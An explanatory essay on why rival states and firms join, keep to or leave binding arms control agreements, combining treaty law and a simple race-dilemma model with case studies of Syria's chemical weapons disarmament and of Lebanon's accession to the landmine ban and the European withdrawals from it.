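# Whether states and firms join binding arms control agreements under competitive pressure

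## What a binding agreement is and why competitors hesitate to sign one

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes, and cut the cost of preparing for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) applies the term to formal treaties, informal guidelines, and arms cuts that one country makes on its own.

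A binding agreement is a commitment that the law treats as an obligation. For a state that means a treaty, and for a firm it means a contract, a licence or a statute. Governments and companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or treaty body can enforce. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not want to create obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

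Rivals often have to decide whether to accept binding limits while under pressure from a war, a recent revolution, or a race for a weapon or technology. Whether they accept the limits and keep to them depends partly on the law and partly on what each expects the other to do.

### How a state becomes bound

Most of the rules on treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which diplomats concluded in 1969 and the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980.

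States usually sign an arms control treaty first, but signing rarely binds them to its terms. It shows that a government is willing to proceed, and until the state makes clear that it will not join, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to the terms by ratifying the treaty, normally when it deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws, but it may fail to win that approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before a treaty can bind the country, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests.

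A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which takes one step instead of two and has the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty binds a state only once the state has consented to it and the treaty has entered into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require ratification by particular states or a particular category of states. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications or accessions and took over ten years to reach that number. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces, in 1991, and it entered into force in late 1994. Its successor, START II, was signed in 1993 but never entered into force.

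A state party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. It must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot plead its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Everyone else is a non-party, and a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. The United States did not sign the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, for instance, so the ban does not restrict American mines. (A treaty rule can harden into customary law that binds outsiders too, but only if states generally come to accept it as law.)

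### How a state gets out

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty by the procedure it sets out, which usually requires notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, it must give the others twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends a state's duties only from the day it takes effect, so it does not excuse earlier violations.

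A state that suspends a treaty claims that its obligations have stopped for a time, while it remains a party. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces. During a lawful suspension, the parties must still avoid acts that would obstruct resuming the treaty.

A serious violation by one party can also release the others from their obligations. If a treaty has two parties and one commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end it. If there are more parties, the rest must agree unanimously to end the treaty or exclude the violator. A single party may suspend the treaty on its own if the breach specially affects it, or if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes everyone's position. A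 weapons ban fits that last description well, because one state's secret arsenal threatens every state that gave up its own.

A party that wants to leave must notify the others, give reasons and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If the dispute continues, any party can take it to a conciliation commission, whose conclusions are only recommendations. A binding agreement therefore creates a legal obligation without guaranteeing that anyone will enforce it.

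Under the Vienna Convention, a government can leave a treaty because circumstances have changed only if nobody foresaw the change, it removes an essential basis of the original consent, and it radically transforms what the state still has to do. A government would have trouble meeting that test if a rival pulled ahead in a race that everyone knew was under way.

Regime change, the replacement of a country's ruling group or system of government, does not release a state from a binding agreement either. Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew its government in 1917 and lost power in 1919. In 1920 the restored government passed a law cancelling his contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator was William Howard Taft, the US Chief Justice. His award in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain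 v. Costa Rica)* (1923) treated it as settled law that a nation keeps its obligations when its government changes. The dispute concerned banknotes and an oil concession, but one of the authorities Taft quoted applied the same principle to treaties.

How war affects treaties is a harder question, and the Vienna Convention expressly left it open. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, addressed it in 18 articles adopted in 2011. The articles are not a treaty; the UN General Assembly took note of them and postponed a decision on their final form. Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* explains their core rule, that the outbreak of fighting does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. Any wartime provisions in the treaty come first, such as the landmine ban's rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. If the text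 gives no answer, the outcome depends on factors such as the treaty's subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the conflict. States at war can still conclude new treaties. A state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its self-defence, but an aggressor may not drop its obligations if it would benefit from doing so.

### How a firm becomes bound

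Firms do not join treaties. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, so even a company's contract with a foreign government falls outside it. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, overriding a concession it had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the concession was both a contract and a treaty, since the League of Nations had helped to settle its terms. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the judges held by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction. They reasoned that Britain was not a party to the contract and that the contract did not regulate relations between the two governments.

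That leaves three routes. One is a contract between rival firms, which the signatories can enforce against one another in court or before an arbitrator. The contract binds only those who sign it, so a newcomer can ignore it. It may also raise problems under competition law, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

A government can bind firms by statute or through licence conditions. This requires no one's consent and covers reluctant firms as well as willing ones. But foreign competitors usually remain free to do what the domestic firms had to give up.

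The remaining route is a treaty that a government carries into national law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, which includes companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Each state must also apply those penalties to its nationals abroad, but only to individuals. The treaty could therefore leave governments free not to punish a company that works through a subsidiary in a non-party state, even if they had to punish its executives.

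The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that oversees the chemical weapons ban, has drawn up a checklist for the national laws that implement the ban. These laws should require licences for plants that make the most tightly controlled chemicals, declarations of sites that handle the less dangerous ones, and company reports to a national authority. Until a legislature passes such a law, the treaty may bind the state but not its firms. In the United States, many treaties have provisions that courts cannot enforce until Congress has legislated.

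A treaty of this kind puts firms in different countries under the same rule only if their governments have joined.

### The race dilemma in numbers

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of arms control worry that without strict enforcement one side will abide by the terms while the other does not. In a simple game that illustrates this worry, two rivals, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

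| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (2 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. The same holds for B, so both race and end up with 2 each. This is a race dilemma. A voluntary promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table unless breaking it lowers the payoff from racing.

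An enforceable agreement adds a penalty for racing. Let *p* be the chance that a violation is detected and *F* the size of the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. The penalty may be money between firms, but between states it is more likely to be sanctions, lost aid or a rival's rearmament. The expected penalty for racing is *p* × *F*, and since racing has a one-point advantage, restraint is the better choice whenever *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With an even chance of detection and a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 1.5, so racing against a restrained rival yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from restraint. If the chance of detection is only one in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 and racing is again the better choice, yielding 3.4 against 3.

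Between great powers there is often nobody to collect a fine. Restraint can still hold if the two meet again and again, because each can punish cheating by going back to racing. Say that each side restrains as long as the other does and races for ever after a violation. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cheating gains one point today (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). The later losses add up to

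*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d* / (1 − *d*),

which is at least 1 when *d* is at least 0.5. So a player who values the next round at half of this one or more does as well or better by keeping the bargain. At *d* = 0.9 cheating gains 1 and costs 9. At *d* = 0.3 it gains 1 and costs about 0.43.

Restraint can last when the weight is above 0.5, but it is not guaranteed, because racing forever is also stable if each side expects the other to race. The threshold also assumes that cheating is discovered after one round. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheat collects the extra point twice before any punishment starts, and the required weight rises to about 0.71. Verification, meaning the inspections, declarations and monitoring by which parties check on one another, can keep the required weight lower by exposing cheating sooner.

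*d* depends on a player's patience and on how likely the player thinks a next round is. A government that weights the next round at 0.9, but sees only an even chance that the bargain will survive a war or a change of regime, should behave as if *d* were 0.45, and at 0.45 cheating is the better choice. Cheating is also the better choice in a race where the first to finish gains a lead that nobody can reverse, since the threat of future punishment then does little to deter it.

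A binding agreement can leave a state worse off if a rival stays outside it. Suppose A accepts a binding limit while B stays out and races. A gets 1, instead of the 2 it would get in a mutual race, and B gets 4. The penalty that was supposed to make the agreement safe now holds A to the worst outcome in the table, because with an expected penalty of 1.5, breaking the agreement and racing would bring A only 0.5. A careful government will therefore want to know who else is joining before it consents. Treaties can address this by entering into force only once particular states have ratified them, or by including withdrawal clauses.

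### Why the numbers do not settle it

The game assumes that both sides want mutual restraint, but they may not. A rival that expects to win the race may prefer racing to any deal on offer. Even when both sides would gain from an agreement, they can disagree over its terms. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) points out that a government that looks too eager invites the other side to demand concessions on an unrelated dispute, which gives advocates of talks in Washington, Moscow and Beijing a reason to hold back. Weisiger also thinks that leaders there have not felt the danger of having no agreement sharply enough, having faced nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis since the Cold War.

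Monitoring can also make a state less secure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to strike it, and inspectors in a company's plant may learn information valuable to its competitors. In the game, this limits *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. If a state will tolerate only enough inspection to make that chance one in ten, the fine must be above 10 to deter it from cheating, and few treaties can threaten a penalty that large.

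Arguments about whether arms control works tend to conflate whether rivals join a treaty, whether they comply with it, and whether they stay in it. The answers can differ for a single treaty. Washington and Moscow signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The United States later accused Russia of violating it, spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and left the treaty in August 2019.

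## Syria and the chemical weapons ban: joining in a civil war, cheating, and a new government

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, in the third year of its civil war, and is still a party to it. President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government is now carrying out the obligations he evaded.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its parties from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, even in reply to a chemical attack. A party that owns such weapons must declare them and the plants that made them, then destroy both under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The ban also covers precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents, and everyday chemicals such as chlorine if the owner intends to poison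 people with them, so the Convention also applies to the civilian chemical industry. The OPCW cannot force a state to comply, but if a party fails to correct a breach, the other parties can suspend its rights in the organisation and refer the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

### From the Ghouta attack to accession

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 people died. Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. The United States blamed Assad's forces and threatened air strikes.

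John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, then suggested that Syria could hand over its chemical weapons, and Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea. On 9 September CNN asked President Barack Obama whether this might avert an American strike. He said it was possible, "if it's real", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Wolf Blitzer of CNN's "The Situation Room"* (2013).

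Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. On the same day the United States and Russia agreed the terms of its disarmament, which the OPCW circulated as *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The terms went well beyond the Convention's ordinary requirements. The two powers expected a full list of weapons and sites within a week. They wanted Syria to destroy its production equipment by November and everything else by the middle of 2014, and to give inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". The Convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, but Syria agreed to apply it provisionally until then.

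On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision along these lines, and the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it that evening in Resolution 2118. Syria was now bound by both a treaty it had joined and a resolution that did not require its consent.

The enforcement clause was weak because any punishment would need another Security Council vote, and Russia had a veto. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order sanctions or the use of force. The US-Russian framework called for such measures if Syria broke the rules, and Kerry told the Council that it would impose them. But Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, insisted that the resolution had not been passed under Chapter VII and allowed no coercion, as the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records. He added that violations must be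 "100 per cent proven".

### Removing and destroying the declared stock

Syria's formal declaration ran to 714 pages. It covered 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to *Syria's CW declaration*, on The Trench, a blog about chemical weapons. Syria listed about 1,000 tonnes of Category 1 chemicals (the most dangerous agents and their precursors), about 290 tonnes of other chemicals, and about 1,230 unfilled munitions. The total weight was about a third higher than outside analysts had expected. Most of the weight was precursors for binary weapons, whose ingredients are kept apart until shortly before use.

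Convoys brought the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and the first shipment left in January 2014. In early July crews loaded the most dangerous of them onto the *Cape Ray*, an American ship carrying two mobile neutralisation units. When the work ended in August, the OPCW (2014) reported that the cargo had consisted of 581 tonnes of a sarin precursor and 19.8 tonnes of ready-to-use mustard agent. Plants in Germany and Finland then disposed of the liquid waste. About 130 tonnes of isopropanol, a common alcohol that is also a sarin ingredient, was destroyed in Syria.

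The shipments ran months behind schedule. Arms Control Today's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship* reports that Syria and Russia blamed the danger to road convoys in a civil war, while other governments put much of the blame on the Syrian government. The last declared chemicals were 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, some in a hazardous condition. A company in Texas finished destroying them in January 2016, eighteen months after the deadline.

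Syria declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, and inspectors accounted for all of it. They also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This was a large disarmament operation for a country at war, and it removed a stockpile that armed groups might otherwise have captured.

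### Why Assad signed

Assad told Russian state television on 12 September that Syria was placing its weapons under international control because of Russia, and denied that American threats had influenced him. Al Arabiya's *Assad: Syria to surrender chemical weapons if U.S. threats end* (2013) reported that in the same interview he refused to surrender them unless the United States stopped threatening to strike. He would have had no reason to set that condition if the threat did not matter to him. The timing also suggests that it did, since Syria had stayed out of the Convention for sixteen years and joined within a month of Ghouta.

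The threat explains what Assad declared much less well. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become a liability he could not use, and that only verified elimination would spare him an attack. But he could avoid the attack by eliminating only the weapons that foreign intelligence services knew about. The United States was not going to bomb Syria over an incomplete declaration. It did bomb Syria after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, but that was to punish Assad for using the weapons, years after he had hidden them.

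Russia pushed Assad into the treaty and then protected him. Russia's brokering of the deal made joining safer for him, because an ally with a Security Council veto would judge any alleged violation. In terms of the race dilemma, the veto lowered the expected penalty for cheating. The Security Council never imposed Chapter VII measures over Syria's chemical weapons. This protection was more valuable to Assad's government than it would have been to an honest party, because the government had kept some of its bombs.

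Joining also weakened Assad less than the tonnage suggests. Much of what he gave up was bulk precursor, and the munitions he declared were empty. He could keep chlorine, which any country may hold for civilian use. The hidden weapons that inspectors found in 2026 included dozens of bombs and rockets. A stock that size would matter little against a foreign army, but it was enough to terrorise a rebel town. Assad seems to have given up the part of his arsenal that was hardest to hide and least useful in the war he was fighting.

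The American threat made Assad sign when he did. He gave up little by signing, but that does not explain the timing, because he could have struck the same bargain in 2012. Russian protection and the ease of holding back part of his chemical weapons program made signing tolerable.

### Hidden weapons and further attacks

Inspectors began finding gaps in Syria's declaration almost at once. Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 problems with it, and seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors could not verify.

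The attacks were evidence of concealment. Syria had supposedly surrendered all its sarin ingredients by the summer of 2014, so if its air force dropped sarin in 2017, it had either hidden some or made more. Either would breach the treaty, as would the attack itself.

Establishing who was responsible took longer. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could determine only whether somebody had used a toxic chemical. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW could name the culprits, but its mandate expired in November 2017. In June 2018 the parties to the Convention voted to give the OPCW an investigation team of its own. That team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in rural Hama. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit the town's hospital.

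Syria refused to cooperate, so the investigators worked largely from witness interviews, laboratory results, munition fragments and information about military flights. Impurities in samples from the 2017 attacks closely resembled those in the precursor that Syria had surrendered in 2014, which helped investigators trace the sarin to stock that Assad had kept.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the problems with its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the treaty's parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote or hold office in the OPCW, or stand for election to the Executive Council. It could still attend meetings, and all its obligations continued. No member had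 received this penalty before, but it was mild for a government accused of using chemical weapons on its own towns.

### Objections from Damascus, Moscow and Beijing

Assad's government denied every attack, and Russia supported it. Russian diplomats have since accused the OPCW of politicising its work and dragging out the case for more than a decade. In September 2026 Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the UN, still spoke of "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government and demanded verifiable evidence, The National reported. China's envoy made a narrower complaint in June 2026, expressing concern that some OPCW accountability bodies had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

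The objection about evidence has some merit. Investigators who cannot visit a site must rely on other people to collect samples there, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. But Syria kept the investigators away, so its government was complaining about a weakness it had caused. Lavrov's demand for complete proof would have made the agreement unenforceable in practice, since no inspector working in a war zone could meet it. The OPCW could hardly have avoided the delay in closing the file while Syria's declaration was incomplete.

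The weapons found in 2026 largely refute the claim that the gaps in Syria's declaration were invented for political reasons. They do not show who ordered any particular attack. Syria's new leaders fought Assad and have an interest in blaming him, but OPCW teams visited the sites and rely on the organisation's designated laboratories for analysis. When the UN Security Council discussed the discovery in June 2026, Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was rushing to "assign blame" before an adequate investigation. He offered no other explanation in the UN's published summary.

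### A new government inherits the treaty

Assad's fall did not end any of Syria's duties. The OPCW says they "remain valid, regardless of any change in government", the same rule Taft applied to Costa Rica's contracts in 1923.

The new government might have tried another way out of the treaty, by arguing that Syria had joined under threat of force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes that the United States threatened in 2013. Neither Syrian government appears to have made this argument. Assad had publicly denied that the threats influenced him, and Resolution 2118 would have required Syria to disarm in any case.

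The authorities that replaced Assad cooperated with the OPCW. When its director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, they accepted all of the organisation's mandates, including that of the team investigating the chemical attacks. Inspectors began visiting sites the next month. Syria had declared 26 locations under Assad, but the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. The Syrian authorities had handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January. By October the total exceeded 100,000 documents, according to Syria's foreign minister, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

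The search has been slow and dangerous. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons stockpiles in Syria, and its foreign minister said it wanted to keep them from "radicals". The UK government (2025) later complained that Israeli military action had delayed OPCW visits. In March 2026 inspectors had to leave the country because of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The Syrian side also failed when 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area after someone had reported them to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

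Inspectors returned in the spring and made their largest discovery in early May. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the coastal north and the centre of the country. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to include weapons, materials and storage sites that Assad had left out.

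On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. Under the 2021 decision, Syria first had to complete everything the OPCW had demanded in 2020, but 19 of the 26 problems remained open. In November 2025 the parties had allowed the Council to decide on the basis of progress instead, and recorded that this set no precedent. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, emphasises that the decision neither accepted the declaration as complete nor affected anyone's criminal responsibility. He heads a Syrian human rights group critical of the old government, and on this point his reading matches the OPCW's documents. The exception rewarded cooperation early, but it also reduced the pressure on Syria to finish.

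Syria has continued to cooperate so far. It destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs in August under OPCW supervision, and its UN ambassador announced on 3 September that destruction had begun. For the first time since 2014, inspectors had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. In October the foreign minister disclosed that Syria was holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial over chemical attacks, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

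Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that the declaration will ever be fully accurate. In October the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late dues, particularly from the United States, might force it to cut back its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

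The new government had reasons to comply besides the treaty. Assad had used these weapons against his opponents, some of whom now run the country, and they have no evident use for what is left. They also wanted Western governments to end Syria's isolation. One day before the OPCW restored Syria's votes, the United States announced that it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The treaty helped mostly in practical ways. There was already an incomplete declaration to correct, a list of open questions and an organisation with a standing mandate to inspect, so the work could start without a new agreement.

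### Libya and Iraq

Libya is the closest parallel. It joined the Convention in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi promised the United States and Britain that he would give up his unconventional weapons. He declared a stock of mustard agent and began destroying it under inspection. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent that he had hidden, some of it already loaded into artillery shells.

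In both countries an autocrat joined under foreign pressure, surrendered most of his stock and kept a reserve, and his successors reported what they found. Two cases are a small sample, and it is biased towards cheating that was discovered, because outsiders seldom get to search the depots of a government that cheats and survives. Inspectors may therefore be missing similar reserves in countries where no revolution has given them access to the records.

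Iraq, unlike Syria, joined the Convention only after its government changed. UN inspectors destroyed most of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons in the 1990s, after his defeat in the Gulf War, under a Security Council resolution that he obstructed. Iraq acceded in 2009, six years after an American-led invasion removed him. Accession eliminated few weapons, because little remained beyond old remnants in sealed bunkers. The new government also had much less reason to cheat, since it had no chemical weapons programme of its own to protect.

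Iraq's commitment has since faced a harder test than Libya's or the new Syrian government's. From 2014 Iraq's government fought the Islamic State group, which no treaty binds. The group seized much of the country and used mustard agent against Kurdish forces in the north. Iraq fought it with conventional weapons and stayed in the Convention.

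## The mine ban: Lebanon joins during a war while Russia's neighbours leave

Lebanon joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines in May 2026, while fighting continued in parts of the country. It had stayed out for over twenty years because of its security situation, and its neighbour Syria has never joined. In the summer of 2025, five European states near Russia gave notice that they would leave it, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. All six cited security reasons.

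### What the treaty forbids and how a state can leave

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. It does not ban mines designed for vehicles. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Each party must also destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, and cannot attach reservations, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The other parties can grant more time for clearance, but not for destroying stocks.

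Canada and like-minded governments wrote the treaty outside the UN's disarmament talks, where any one country could block a ban. That made a total ban possible, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, so a country that joined gave up mines without a matching promise from some of the countries it might have to fight. That makes sense only for a government that expects mines to harm its own people more than they would harm an enemy.

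Some governments have wanted matching commitments from others before joining. In 1997 Armenia said its full participation depended on similar commitments from others in its region, and in 2023 Azerbaijan told the treaty's parties that Armenia's military posture was keeping it from joining. The UN's disarmament office collected both statements (UNODA, 2025). Neither country has joined.

The treaty has no inspectorate like the OPCW. Parties must file annual reports on their own stocks and minefields, but many don't. Much of the independent checking comes from Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign has an interest in exposing violations, but many of its findings rest on photographs and videos that others can check. According to a summary of the latest edition by Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributes to the report, 157 of the treaty's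 162 parties report having no stockpile, and 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Under Article 20, a party that wants to leave must notify the others and explain its reasons in full, and its exit takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it stays in the treaty until the conflict ends. A government that gives notice in January and is invaded in June must therefore keep to the ban for the whole war. The clause applies to both attacker and victim. Other weapons bans are easier to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, even in wartime.

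### Lebanon's reasons

Lebanon's government had shown interest in the treaty since the early 2000s but always cited the security situation as an obstacle (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In January 2026 the cabinet approved accession by decree. Lebanon deposited its documents with the UN on 1 May, and the treaty entered into force for it on 1 November. The fighting in the country was mainly between Israel, which has not joined the treaty, and Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, which cannot join treaties.

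Rizkallah (2026), a brigadier general in the Lebanese army, gave the reasons for joining in a post for an International Committee of the Red Cross blog. He argues that an army cannot control who steps on a mine or when, so minefields laid for defence still keep farmers off their land and families out of their villages after the fighting stops. He says waiting for better security had only prolonged the danger. He also expects the treaty to bring steadier support from foreign partners, and describes accession as "formal recognition of a path already taken".

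That description suggests that Lebanon gave up very little. It told the other states in 2009 that it had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines. Its army already ran a national clearance programme that removes thousands of mines a year, so the treaty's duty to clear mines mostly repeats work Lebanon had already taken on. At the end of 2024 at least 15.79 square kilometres remained mined, and UN peacekeepers had estimated that mines and cluster munitions affected at least 200,000 people. The army was far weaker than Israel's and largely stayed out of the 2024 war between Israel and Hezbollah, and minefields played no obvious part in its plans.

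Lebanon may also be joining to get foreign aid for mine clearance. The treaty gives its parties a right to seek help from one another, and Rizkallah asks for long-term support in place of scattered projects. Clearance programmes depend on a few donors, and money is tight. Five donors provided 62 per cent of all funding in 2025, Ukraine received 28 per cent of the total, and the American freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes worldwide, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

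Lebanon also had minefields and no mine industry in 2009, so having little to give up explains why it was willing to join but not why it joined in 2026. The funding squeeze and a change of leadership fit the timing better. In early 2025 Joseph Aoun, a former army commander, became president, and Nawaf Salam, a former president of the International Court of Justice, became prime minister. The cabinet approved accession within a year of Salam's government taking office, though the evidence for a link is only circumstantial.

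Lebanon's accession shows that a government can join during a war, but it is weak evidence that a government will give up a weapon its own army wants. A party must also prevent and punish mine use by anyone on territory under its control, which in Lebanon would include Hezbollah's fighters. Rizkallah leaves out this duty, though it may be the harder one to meet.

### Others who joined in or after a war

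Croatia signed the treaty in December 1997, two years after its war of independence ended. At the time, officials suspected mines across 13,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the country. Croatia issued its last clearance certificate in February 2026. Osijek031's *Uništeno više od 63.000 mina! Hrvatska i službeno bez minske opasnosti* reports that by then it had destroyed more than 63,000 mines and spent over €1.2 billion, most of it from its own budget. Clearance took far longer than the ten years the treaty allows, and the other parties extended Croatia's deadline.

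Colombia joined in the middle of its war with the FARC guerrillas, and Angola soon after its long civil war ended. Both asked in December 2025 for more time to finish clearing their land, and the parties gave Angola until the end of 2030, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Like Lebanon, Colombia was fighting on its own territory, and the guerrillas laid most of the mines. The army lost little by giving up mines, and the ban put the government on the side of the villagers who were stepping on them. The calculation is different for a country that expects a large foreign army to cross its border.

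Rebel groups cannot join the mine ban treaty, so Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, offers them a deed of commitment instead. A group's leaders sign a promise not to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They also agree to cooperate in mine clearance, to let Geneva Call monitor them and to order their commanders to comply. The canton of Geneva keeps the signed deeds. The deeds are voluntary, but their monitoring is stricter than anything the treaty imposes on a state by default.

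Dozens of armed groups have signed, including the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, which did so while fighting the government in Khartoum. South Sudan, the country it went on to govern, is now a party to the treaty itself. A group that hopes to run a state has reason to act as a state would, and it often lives among the civilians its mines would kill. Groups without such ambitions have less reason to sign. Landmine Monitor 2026 reports mine use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan and parts of West and Central Africa.

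### Five countries leave

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. The five that have since left all gave the required six months' notice, and none was at war when the notice period ended.

| State | Notice | Exit took effect | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Wants to buy them, reportedly with EU funds |
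| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | In talks with Poland and Ukraine on production |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

The neighbours of Russia that left the treaty cited the "security situation in our region", as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. Russia had mined Ukraine on a huge scale, and these governments feared having to fight the same army without mines of their own. Finland and Poland had joined the treaty only in 2012, in a calmer period. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. It gave similar reasons.

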